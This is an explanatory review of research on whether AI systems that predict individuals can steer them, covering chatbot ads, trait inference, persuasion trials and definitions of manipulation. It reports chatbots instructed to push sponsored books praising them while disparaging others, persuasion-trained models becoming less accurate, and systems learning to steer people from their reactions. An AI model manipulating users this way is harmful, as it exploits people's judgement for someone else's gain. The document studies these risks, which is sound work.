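# AI models that predict individuals well enough to steer them

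## What predicting and steering a person mean

Online shops estimate what a customer might buy, and social networks estimate which post will hold a reader's attention. Chatbots that run on large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text) have more information, because people tell them about their work, money and families in full sentences, often over months. This raises worries about privacy, and about whether a system able to predict a person could also steer that person. Steering means moving someone's beliefs or choices, by any means, towards a target that someone else has set. Researchers disagree about how closely the two abilities are linked, partly because the word "prediction" covers several different achievements.

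### From a chat history to a changed choice

Ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, are a convenient example. OpenAI began testing them in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. Saved memories can also inform the choice if the user leaves personalisation and memory on, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them separate from the chatbot's answers and does not show chats to advertisers.

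A nurse might spend six months asking ChatGPT for quick recipes and help planning around late shifts, and then see an ad for a meal kit. The system may have inferred that she works evenings and has young children. This is trait inference, which means estimating a stable fact about a person from what they wrote or did. The system may also have predicted that she will order a meal kit this month. This is choice prediction, which means forecasting what a particular person will do in a given situation. Predicting her response to the ad is a third task, which means estimating how much more likely she is to order if she sees the ad than if she doesn't. The ad changes her choice only if she orders and would not have done so otherwise.

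Success at one of these steps does not guarantee the next. Plenty of parents on late shifts never buy a meal kit; they cook on Sundays and freeze it. Traits narrow the range of likely choices without settling any of them. (A forecast can also do without traits altogether. If she has ordered a kit in each of the last five months, nobody needs her personality to guess the sixth.)

The gap between predicting a choice and predicting a response is easier to overlook. If the nurse orders every month anyway, a system can forecast her next order almost perfectly and the ad will still achieve nothing. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, set this out in the notation that statisticians use for cause and effect. Write Y(1) for what a person does after getting a message and Y(0) for what the same person does without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and nobody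 ever observes both terms. An experimenter can only assign the message at random and compare similar people, which gives the average effect among people with characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The data came from reminders to New York community college students to renew their financial aid applications. Sending the reminders first to the students least likely to file was a very poor policy, even though those students might seem to need them most.

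A correct forecast of how someone would respond to a message can't steer them if they never see it. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive (Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*). The nurse may scroll past the ad or pay for an ad-free plan. Outsiders can also mistake an attempt to steer someone for a success. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) notes that a chat transcript in which an assistant recommends a product is not evidence that anyone bought it. Clicks are also weak evidence, since a click from someone who was going to order anyway looks like any other.

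In a conversation, the steps don't have to happen in order. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents in September 2026. These are business-sponsored chatbots that a user can talk to after clicking an ad. A seller with such a chatbot doesn't need to know much about the nurse beforehand, because she can supply the information herself and her replies show which pitch is working.

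### Measuring prediction

A correlation measures how well a model predicts traits that come as scores, such as how outgoing someone is. It is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely the predicted and actual scores rise and fall together. Say five users score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a questionnaire, and a model guesses 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. The correlation is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if every guess were ten points higher, because correlation depends on how people's scores compare with one another, not on whether any single guess is right. A middling correlation also improves predictions about individuals less than it might seem to. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the guesses account for, so a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16%. The typical error about one person is then only about 8% smaller than it would be if the model guessed the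 average for everyone.

The usual measure for predictions of categories and choices is accuracy, the share of guesses that are right. Accuracy means little unless it is compared with a baseline that ignores the individual. In the 2017 round of the New York experiment, 37% of the students who got no extra reminders filed by the deadline. Predicting "will not file" for all of them would therefore have been right 63% of the time, and a model with 65% accuracy would have been two percentage points better.

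Accuracy is most misleading when the trait is rare. Suppose 10 users in 100 are new parents. A model that never flags anyone is 90% accurate but useless. The F1 score deals with this by combining precision (the share of flagged users who are new parents) and recall (the share of new parents the model flags). If the model flags 8 people and 6 of them are new parents, precision is 75%, recall is 60%, and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 67%, compared with zero for the model that flags no one.

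F1 and accuracy can differ widely on the same data. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports both for a model guessing which of four countries each of 1,057 users came from. With the first 5% of each chat history, accuracy was 58.6%, while F1, weighted by the number of users from each country, was 70.4%. The researchers counted answers outside the four countries as errors. Such an answer lowers recall for the user's true country but doesn't lower precision for any of the four, so F1 is higher than accuracy. Comparing the F1 from one study with the accuracy from another could therefore show a 12-point gap even when the models are equally skilled.

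People are also inconsistent, which limits how well anything can predict their answers. Test-retest consistency is how often people repeat their earlier answers when asked again. Normalised accuracy is a model's accuracy divided by that consistency. If someone repeats 80 answers out of 100 and the model matches 68, the normalised accuracy is 85%.

The best-known figure in the field is 85%, the score that digital twins reached on a long-running American social survey. A digital twin is a language model that receives rich data about a real person and answers as that person would. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a twin of every one, in a study now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses, the 85% is relative to how well participants reproduced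 their own answers two weeks later, not a raw rate of agreement. Twins given only demographic facts reached about 70%, so the interview added roughly 15 points.

Normalised accuracy divides a model's accuracy by the rate at which the person repeats their own answers, so a model can score well despite many errors. If a person repeats only 60 of 100 answers when retested, a model that matches 51 of the 100 scores 85%, though it is wrong about half the time. Test-retest consistency is also a ceiling only by convention, and a model can exceed it. If a person answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, at random, two of their answers will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always guesses "yes" will be right 70% of the time, which gives it a normalised accuracy of about 121%.

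### Measuring influence

A persuasive effect is the difference in attitude or behaviour between people exposed to persuasion and a control group. When the outcome is a yes-or-no choice, researchers give the effect in percentage points. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had regular readers of e-books choose a title from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the products were marked as sponsored. Of the readers who used a search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books. Each reader in the chatbot group was randomly assigned one of five models: Qwen3 235b, DeepSeek v3.2, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. Sponsored books were chosen nearly three times as often with the chatbot as with the search page, a persuasive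 effect of 38.8 percentage points.

The size of such effects depends on the comparison group. Measured against a chatbot that placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, the effect falls to 34.4 points. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, used a more demanding control, in which people read information cards that already favoured one side. Its effects are therefore what the conversation adds to the slanted cards, and they would probably be larger if compared with people who had read nothing.

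Attitude studies are also easy to misread, because their "points" are a different unit. Simon describes an experiment with more than 42,000 British participants and 19 language models, in which political conversations moved attitudes by an average of around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to a control group. This does not mean that 10% of participants changed sides. Everyone could have moved 10 points, or a fifth of them could have moved 50 and the rest not at all.

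None of these figures isolates the effect of personal data. Measuring that effect requires a comparison with a generic message, which uses the same wording, or the same instructions to the AI, for every recipient. Tailoring (or personalisation) means changing a message or conversation to fit data about its recipient. The tailoring gain is the persuasive effect of the tailored message minus that of the best generic one. If a generic ad raises orders by 6 points and a tailored ad raises them by 7, the tailoring gain is 1 point. In the book experiment, the chatbots did tailor their pitches to the reader, far more often for sponsored books than for others. But the 38.8 points are not a tailoring gain, because no group of readers talked to an equally pushy chatbot that didn't tailor its pitches.

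Response variation is how much the effect of one message differs from person to person. If an ad raises orders by 5 points for every kind of customer, a seller gains nothing by choosing whom to show it to. If it raises orders by 15 points among half of them and lowers orders by 5 among the rest, the average effect is still 5 points, but a seller who can tell the halves apart will get more orders by showing it only to the first.

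### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

None of these measures shows how the change happened. A persuasive effect of 10 points might come from good arguments or from lies, and most people would care about the difference.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion broadly, as any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change a person's beliefs, preferences or actions; it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their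 decision. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it relies on incentives that nobody could reasonably resist, such as a threat of physical harm. Google DeepMind's later testing builds on this account.

On this account, an ad that tells the nurse the price and cooking time of a meal kit is rational persuasion, while one that invents a countdown to the end of an offer is manipulation. Tailoring an ad to her does not by itself change which of the two it is, and El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation lowest of their six mechanisms for risk of harm. Their example is recommending a train to one traveller for its speed and to another for its small carbon footprint. They are concerned about what tailoring can amplify, such as scare stories directed at people prone to anxiety.

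*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by targeting weak points in how that person decides, and the person is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. Persuasion, in the paper's narrower sense, means offering reasons that a person can think over. Coercion means constraining someone's options until only one rational course is left. Both happen in the open, so people feel forced when they are coerced but feel played when they discover they were manipulated.

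The two accounts agree on most ordinary cases, including deception, but disagree about an open guilt trip. Suppose the sponsored agent tells the nurse that a good mother would not serve toast again, and makes no secret of trying to shame her into an order. El-Sayed and colleagues list guilt appeals among manipulative strategies, which they place near the top of their risk ranking, and their three-part definition does not require the influence to be hidden. Susser and colleagues would call it a failed attempt at manipulation because, they argue, once she sees what the agent is doing, she can take that into account when she decides.

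The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the system detects that she gives in most easily after a late shift, and delays an entirely truthful ad until then. Susser and colleagues would count this as manipulation because it is covert and targets a weakness. It is less clear whether the Google DeepMind definition covers it, since the ad misrepresents nothing and tiredness is not obviously a cognitive bias.

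Both examples fit a broader definition of manipulation as steering that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. Under this definition, manipulation is often hidden but doesn't have to be. Lawmakers draw the line in yet another way, often based on how much harm resulted.

The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence. Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often the model used manipulative cues and how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour, and found that the frequency of cues did not consistently predict the amount of change. They call the change "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because both fair and unfair tactics may have contributed to it. Someone who uses Susser and colleagues' definition would also want to count how many people noticed the influence.

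In one version of their experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned readers that the chatbot would promote some books, and they labeled each of those books "Sponsored". Of these readers, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without the warning. The chatbots used much the same tactics with the label as without it, praising sponsored books lavishly while adding caveats to the others or describing them flatly. Whether this was manipulation is hard to settle. On the Google DeepMind definition, such slanted descriptions are a good candidate for manipulation even when the books are labeled. On the hidden-influence definition, the answer depends on what has to be hidden, because readers knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books but probably few knew that it was also talking down the rest.

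## Four views on whether prediction gives power over people

Researchers who disagree about AI and influence have mostly read the same experiments. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbot persuasion, cites evidence that messages matched to a person's personality or values can persuade better than generic ones, but it also cites large studies that found tailoring adds little to a strong generic prompt.

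Some people conclude that knowing a person makes influence much stronger. Others think it adds little, because a good argument moves most people by similar amounts. A third group worries about systems that learn from people's reactions and need no profile. And some philosophers and lawyers object to exploiting a person's weaknesses, however well it works. These views overlap. For example, staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, helped produce the largest study in which tailoring added little, but also warn about influence that builds up over time.

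### Tailoring strengthens influence, and AI makes it cheap

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) call matching messages to a recipient's psychology "one of the most powerful forms of behavioral influence". They argue that its use was limited until recently because someone had to work out each person's psychological profile and then write a message to suit it.

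Predictive algorithms removed much of the cost of measuring personality by estimating it from Facebook Likes, posts, card spending and phone data. The psychologist Michal Kosinski and his collaborators did some of the best-known work on this. He and Sandra Matz also co-wrote the 2017 paper "Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion". Language models removed the cost of writing a different ad for each personality trait, because a one-line prompt that names the trait is enough to produce one. Matz and colleagues expect companies to join the two steps, so that software profiles a customer, writes the ad, shows it and adjusts it to the customer's reaction, all at "nearly no cost".

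Their argument has three premises: a message is more persuasive when it is matched to the person, AI can work out what to match and write the message, and both steps now cost almost nothing. They conclude that anyone with data on many people can influence those people more than was practical before.

The premises must all be true at once, and Matz and colleagues tested them only in part. Their participants filled in personality questionnaires, so the messages matched what people had reported about themselves rather than what an algorithm had guessed. The researchers acknowledge that profiles from digital traces could contain substantial errors or go out of date. If the guesses are poor, a company could produce profiles and messages cheaply and still match few people with the right message.

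Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, call easy personalisation a "particularly menacing" aspect of AI persuasion because they needed so little data to achieve it. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, became more persuasive in online debates when it was given six facts about its opponent (gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation) and a very simple instruction to use them. They extrapolate that personality traits, moral values and better prompts could probably produce stronger effects.

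They also suggest that tailoring probably worked through GPT-4's choice of arguments, since its style hardly changed when it had personal data. In an interview for *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”* (Dolan, 2025), Francesco Salvi said that GPT-4 presented a universal basic income to Republicans as a source of growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. Human debaters got no benefit from the same six facts. Salvi thinks most people don't know how to tailor an argument on the fly, though the debates also gave them very little time to try. AI lowers the cost of persuasion, and if Salvi is right, it also supplies a skill that most human persuaders lack.

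Almog Simchon, Matthew Edwards and Stephan Lewandowsky argue in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that small gains from tailoring messages become substantial when a campaign reaches enough people. One extra percentage point among a million voters is indeed 10,000 voters. But a generic message can reach the same million people, and its effect grows in the same proportion, so a larger audience doesn't increase tailoring's share of the total effect.

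The most direct evidence against this position would be a series of trials in which the tailoring gain stayed flat as the data got richer and more accurate. If knowing a person gives power over them, knowing more should give more power. It would also damage the position if messages tailored to the wrong traits worked as well as messages tailored to the right ones, since the personal data would then make no difference. Holders of this view can always answer a null result by saying the next study needs richer data or a better model. They might be right, but they would need to say in advance how rich the data has to be.

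Some of their own results and statements give reason for caution. Matz and colleagues found stronger effects on how persuasive people thought an ad was than on how much they said they would pay. Salvi called the debate result "a landslide", but he was referring to the comparison with human debaters, not to the gain from tailoring. He also conceded that there was no evidence that AI had played a significant role in the 2024 elections, though he added that such influence is hard to trace.

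### People respond alike, and attention is scarce

The political scientist Alexander Coppock doubts the premise that different people need different messages. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), he argues that facts and arguments move Democrats and Republicans, or the young and the old, "in the same direction and by about the same amount". He pictures a graph with one line for Democrats and one for Republicans, each showing how the group's support for a policy changes as its members go from hearing arguments against the policy to hearing arguments for it. The lines sit at different heights because the groups disagree, but they are parallel because the arguments move both groups about equally.

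Most prediction of opinions estimates what opinion a person already holds (the height of the line), but persuasion depends on how much an argument would change that opinion (the slope). A model could correctly predict the nurse's views on immigration from her chats without being able to predict which argument would change them. In the notation of the previous section, Coppock claims that τ(x) is nearly the same for every x.

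Put together with the work of Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and Felix Simon, the argument goes like this:

1. An argument that persuades one kind of person usually persuades other kinds by a similar amount.
2. So the argument that works best on average is close to the best one for nearly everybody, and personal data rarely gives a reason to choose another.
3. Getting people to pay attention, and to keep paying it, limits influence more than the choice of argument does.
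4. Therefore better prediction of individuals adds little power over them.

Coppock distinguishes two versions of his hypothesis. The strong version is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. He says this is trivially easy to falsify, and a few of his own experiments do so. The weak version is that information never moves one group towards a position and another group away from it. He found no such backlash in any of his experiments. The case against tailoring requires a claim stronger than the weak version but weaker than the strong one. Even without backlash, tailoring could help if one argument worked much better on some people and another worked much better on the rest. But if such differences were real but tiny, tailoring could fail to be worthwhile even though the strong version was false.

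Whether a difference in persuasion between groups is small enough to ignore depends partly on the purpose. In Coppock's opening example, a newspaper article in favour of a flat tax moved Republicans about twice as far as Democrats in an online sample. He counts this as parallel persuasion because both groups moved in the same direction and by broadly similar amounts. But the difference might matter a good deal to a campaign that can afford to show the article to only half the public.

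Coppock's claim has two other limits that matter for AI. It covers facts and arguments, but not group cues, which are messages about who supports what. News that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support among Republican voters and lowers it among Democratic ones. A chatbot that tells each user that people like them favour something is using a group cue, so it would need to know who they are. Coppock also compares broad groups, such as the young and the old or the more and less educated. People may still respond differently in ways that only a long chat history would reveal, but we can't assume they do. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for large differences behind the small average effects of presidential campaign ads and found little sign of them.

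For conversations with AI, the main support for the view that persuasive power doesn't come from knowledge of the individual is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). They found that personal data mattered less than training a model to persuade or telling it to use plenty of facts. They still think AI could become more persuasive than elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly, and they found that the most persuasive settings also tended to make models less accurate.

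Tappin's earlier work with David Rand and others had more mixed results. According to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, choosing political ads by one characteristic of the viewer worked better than showing everyone the single best ad, but using more characteristics added nothing. It may therefore be useful to know roughly who someone is, but not to have a detailed profile of them. Rand said that targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control".

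The premise about attention could hold even if the claim about parallel responses failed. Hackenburg and colleagues call attention a "critical bottleneck" because long conversations full of information changed minds best in their experiments, and they don't know whether many people would sit through them unpaid. Simon also treats attention as the first obstacle, but thinks changing a view people already hold is even harder.

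This premise is most convincing when a campaign has to find an audience. It is weaker when a company runs an assistant that people already consult every day about shopping, health or work. The nurse may have no interest in discussing tax policy with ChatGPT, but she has already asked it about dinner, so the company doesn't need to lure her into a conversation.

Large differences in how people respond to the same message would be evidence against this second account of persuasion, if someone could predict those differences in advance. The account would also be weaker if tailoring messages increased persuasion as much as better training or more facts do. Its premise about attention would be wrong if ordinary users, without being paid, had long conversations on contested subjects with assistants that were trying to change their minds.

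### What Matz and Hackenburg disagree about

The two camps have argued with each other in print, but they disagree less than their headlines suggest. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to people's demographics were no more persuasive than its best untailored ones. Jacob Teeny and Matz replied that nobody should treat this as proof that AI can't improve tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, writing that they had never claimed otherwise and expected later experiments to find some advantage. They concluded that tailoring with the models of the time was not guaranteed to help, and that effective tailoring might require richer data and more elaborate methods than many people had assumed.

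Teeny and Matz disagree with Hackenburg and Margetts about which data should matter. Teeny and Matz said that tailoring messages to simple demographic facts would be expected to produce a null result, because psychological traits are a better basis for tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts called this "a puzzling claim". They replied that decades of research link party, race, age and gender to people's political attitudes, votes and receptivity to messages, and that political campaigns can actually get this information. Coppock's distinction weakens part of this reply, because evidence that party and age predict people's political views doesn't show that they predict what will persuade them. Only the research on receptivity is relevant to that.

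*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that studies using psychological data have tended to find gains in persuasion, while studies using demographic data have not. It also warns that the studies differ in too many other ways for anyone to attribute the difference in results to the type of data. Salvi's debate study doesn't fit this pattern, since GPT-4 became more persuasive with demographic facts alone. But GPT-4 was answering a live opponent in that study, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts tested written messages.

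The camps also tend to measure different things. Matz and colleagues and Simchon and colleagues relied heavily on asking people how persuasive they found an ad. Hackenburg and Margetts measured whether attitudes changed, and they list this among the strengths of their design. These measures can give different results, since someone might enjoy an ad that seems made for them and be no more likely to buy. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they donated.

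*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, suggests that whether tailoring works is not the most useful question, because a persuader who can tailor has strictly more options than one who can't. A system with personal data can always ignore it and send everyone the generic message, so its best possible strategy can't be worse than the generic one. An actual system can still do worse if it misjudges people or replaces a strong general argument with a weak one that fits their profile. It is therefore more useful to measure how large the gain is and under what conditions it occurs.

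### Systems can learn to steer without a profile

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a system that steers people based on their choices, without needing to know their age, politics or personality. The researchers trained one model to predict what people would do next in simple computer games. They then trained a second system against that model, rewarding the system whenever the simulated player made the intended choice. It could also steer real players. Both camps, by contrast, usually picture a persuader who starts with facts about a person and then composes a message.

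The researchers open their paper by noting that "Advertisers, confidence tricksters, politicians, and rogues of all varieties" have always wanted to influence decisions. They argue that doing so efficiently requires a model that predicts human choices well even in unusual situations. So they think prediction gives power, but only if the system can forecast how a person will react to each thing it might do. A record of the person's reactions is a more direct basis for that forecast than a personality score, which is at best an indirect one.

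Amir Dezfouli, who worked at the Australian science agency CSIRO, described the work as theoretical and its implications as "potentially quite staggering" in a news release (CSIRO, 2021). He and his colleagues stress that the method can also serve good ends, and in one of their games they used it to bring about a fair outcome.

Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute argues in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) that influence accumulates and can grow with repeated exposure, and that it depends on who the user is and where they meet the system. She separates deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking (behaviour that encourages people to treat an AI as a social partner), but notes that they can reinforce one another. For example, a system that has built rapport over weeks could use what it has learned in that time to persuade. Her team's month-long trial found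 that people came to want more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less.

Gausen's concern about training follows from this. Developers often train models on what users prefer in the moment. If people like a behaviour at first but are worse off for it later, such training will tend to select that behaviour, even if nobody intends it to. Micah Carroll, who researches AI safety, has made a similar argument about recommendation systems and chatbots that learn from user feedback.

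The premises are that a system can learn which actions lead to which reactions without an explicit profile, that training on those reactions will find influential behaviour nobody designed, and that some of the effects appear only after repeated contact. If they hold, a trial that compares one tailored message with one generic message in a single session is a poor test of this kind of influence. A null result would be weak evidence about whether a companion app influences someone who has used it for a year.

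Rand, who is more sceptical, concedes part of this. He told MIT News that a platform selling goods can see who bought them and use that to keep improving its targeting, whereas a political campaign rarely finds out whose mind it changed or how they voted. If targeting depends on feedback, evidence from politics may understate how well it can work in commerce.

The work of Hackenburg and colleagues also supports one side less clearly than their ranking suggests. To train models to persuade, they built a system that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's belief, given the conversation so far, and then picked the reply with the largest predicted effect. This method learns from people's reactions, but they classify it as training rather than personalisation. Even their chatbots without this training received each participant's messages before answering. Researchers in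 this field call a chatbot generic if it gets the same instructions for everyone, even though its conversations differ from person to person. Experiments that find little gain from giving a model personal data beforehand therefore don't establish how much it gains from what people tell it during the conversation.

This position would be weaker if, in trials lasting weeks or months, systems trained on people's reactions influenced them no more than systems without that training, or if their influence levelled off early. It would also be weaker if tricks that work in simple games failed in decisions people care about. The claim about single sessions needs some care too. Dezfouli's games were short, so brief experiments can detect some kinds of learned steering, but they can't measure slow accumulation. Gausen calls randomised trials the gold standard and wants more of them. Month-long trials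 like her team's are useful because explaining away every null result as "the trial was too short" would make the claim impossible to test.

### Exploiting a weakness is wrong at any effect size

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum would still object even if tailoring showed no gain in any trial. They accept that hidden influence can cost people money, but they think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to decide for reasons they recognise as their own. Someone who secretly exploits a person's weaknesses treats that person as a thing to operate rather than someone to reason with. If people have a claim not to be treated that way, and some uses of prediction treat them that way, then those uses are wrong whatever their average effect and however accurate the model is.

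The nurse's case shows why averages can mislead. Suppose timing the meal-kit ad for the end of a late shift changes the decision of one customer in a thousand. That average effect, a tenth of a percentage point, would be very hard to detect in a trial. But the one customer has still lost something, and she can't complain because she doesn't know it happened.

It is harder to say what the company has done to the other 999 customers. Susser and his co-authors count manipulation that changes nothing as only an attempt. One could reply that the attempt is still objectionable, as a lie is when nobody believes it. One could also say that the company misused what it knew about all 1,000 customers, but that objection is about privacy and would also apply to some uses of data that steer nobody.

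Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, reaches a similar conclusion for slightly different reasons. He considers influence manipulative when it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. He objects to manipulation out of concern for both autonomy and welfare. Manipulators often know less than the person does about what would be good for that person, and they often serve their own interests anyway. Better prediction weakens the point about ignorance, since a system might know quite well what someone will later be glad to have chosen. But it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a shop that could predict regret perfectly would still profit from sales that customers regret.

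Accuracy still matters to some extent, because exploiting a weakness involves finding it. A system that sends ads at random times will sometimes reach the nurse when she is exhausted, but few people would say that it had exploited her. The morally important step is detecting a weakness and acting on it. This may take very little predictive skill, since the nurse's work rota would be enough to tell when she is likely to be exhausted.

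An experiment alone couldn't refute this moral argument, but facts can show how often it applies. If persuasive systems mostly give everyone the same facts, they may mislead people, but they aren't exploiting anyone's particular weakness. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports that targeted messages kept an advantage even when people were warned. Matz and colleagues also found that tailoring largely kept its effect when people knew about it. These findings are awkward for the view that the wrong lies entirely in secrecy, because a warning could end the secrecy without ending the influence. They fit better with the broader definition in the previous section, under which open exploitation can also be manipulation.

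Counterexamples are a stronger challenge to the argument than trials are. A friend who waits until someone has calmed down before raising a difficult subject is using knowledge of that person's state of mind, probably without mentioning it, yet this seems kind. Defenders can answer that the friend is avoiding a weakness rather than using one. That seems right, but they then need to explain which states count as weaknesses. Otherwise, the argument would imply that much ordinary tact is wrong.

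### The questions in dispute

Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts, and others would survive agreement on all the facts.

1. **How accurately can models infer a person's traits from ordinary data?** The case for cheap mass tailoring depends on inferred profiles that are good enough to replace questionnaires. Steering that learns from reactions doesn't.
2. **How accurately can they predict what one particular person will choose?** Part of the answer is how much they add to habit, demographics and a guess at the most common choice.
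3. **How much do people differ in their response to the same message, and can anyone predict the difference?** Coppock expects little variation worth exploiting. If he is right, even a perfect profile would add little to a good argument.
4. **Do tailored messages beat the best generic ones in a direct comparison?** Matz and Salvi expect the gain to grow as the data improves. Hackenburg and Tappin expect it to stay small beside other ways of making a model persuasive.
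5. **How strong can influence be without personal data?** If training and a supply of facts do most of the work, restricting access to profiles would leave most of the power where it is.
6. **Do systems that learn from a person's reactions find more effective ways to steer, and does their influence build up over time?** Dezfouli and Gausen think so.
7. **Do the effects survive outside experiments?** Simon and Hackenburg point to attention. Much depends on whether the persuader has to find an audience or already has one.
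8. **Should developers test how far a system moves people, or how it moves them?** Someone worried about power would look first at the size of the change. Someone worried about autonomy would look at the tactics, including the ones that failed.
9. **Should the law forbid a kind of conduct, or only conduct that causes serious harm?** Susser and his co-authors give a reason to act before anyone has measured a loss, while people who expect small effects may see little reason to regulate tailoring in particular.
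10. **Is there a level of predictive power at which developers and lawmakers should act?** Those who think knowledge of a person drives influence have reason to look for one. Those who locate the danger in feedback would watch what a system learns from and for how long, and those who object to exploitation as such would say that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure.

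## How accurately models infer personal traits

Mass tailoring at low cost depends on profiles inferred from ordinary data, and the accuracy of those profiles varies by trait. Language models can often infer someone's country from a little of their chat history. Their guesses about personality are much less accurate, and in some tests a model given a person's posts did no better than one given none.

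### From Facebook Likes to Reddit comments

Much of the early research used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app that gave people personality questionnaires. Many users agreed to share their scores and Facebook activity with researchers. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used this data for a 2013 paper, "Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior". They made a table with a row for every user and a column for every page users had Liked. Each user had Liked only a tiny share of the pages, so they compressed the columns into far fewer dimensions, each summarising pages that appealed to the same people. They then fitted equations that predicted each trait from a weighted sum of those dimensions.

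Such a model needs no information about what a page is about. If fans of a certain band tend to be introverted, Liking the band pushes the prediction towards introversion, whatever the reason. But to estimate the weights, researchers need data from thousands of people whose traits they already know.

In 2015, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared personality predictions based on users' Likes with the judgements of friends, relatives and colleagues, who filled in a short personality questionnaire about each user. Given enough Likes, the computer's scores matched the users' own answers more closely than a typical friend's did. This famous result used people's opinions of themselves as the standard of accuracy, but a friend who rates someone as less agreeable than they rate themselves may well be right.

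Language models can infer personality without training on labelled examples, because they have absorbed associations between words and kinds of people from their training text. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the status updates of 1,000 myPersonality users and asked for personality scores. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own scores, similar to that of models trained specifically for the task. This correlation accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in scores between people.

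Facts about a person's circumstances looked far easier to infer. In one example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), someone complains online about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer came from Melbourne, which is known for this manoeuvre. The researchers tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles and eight attributes, including location, age, sex, occupation and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. It cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took far less time.

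GPT-4's 85% accuracy measures how often it agreed with a careful human reader when the text contained a usable clue, not how much it could work out about the Reddit users overall. The users never confirmed their details; the researchers read the comments themselves and recorded an attribute when they could work it out. They recorded 1,184 of a possible 4,160 attributes (eight for each of 520 profiles), or 28%, and recorded income for only about one profile in ten. They had also restricted the comments to forums likely to reveal personal details. The agreement is still impressive, especially since the readers could see forum names and search the web for hard cases, and the models could not.

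### What a filtered chat history gives away

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* is a better test, because its participants reported their own details. S M Mehedi Zaman and Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University collected complete ChatGPT histories from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. To test what a model could infer without explicit disclosures, they removed every message in which Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, found that users had identified themselves by age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. For example, they would remove "As a 25 year old woman, what should I do?" but keep "How do I pay my loan?" They also excluded people with ten or fewer messages.

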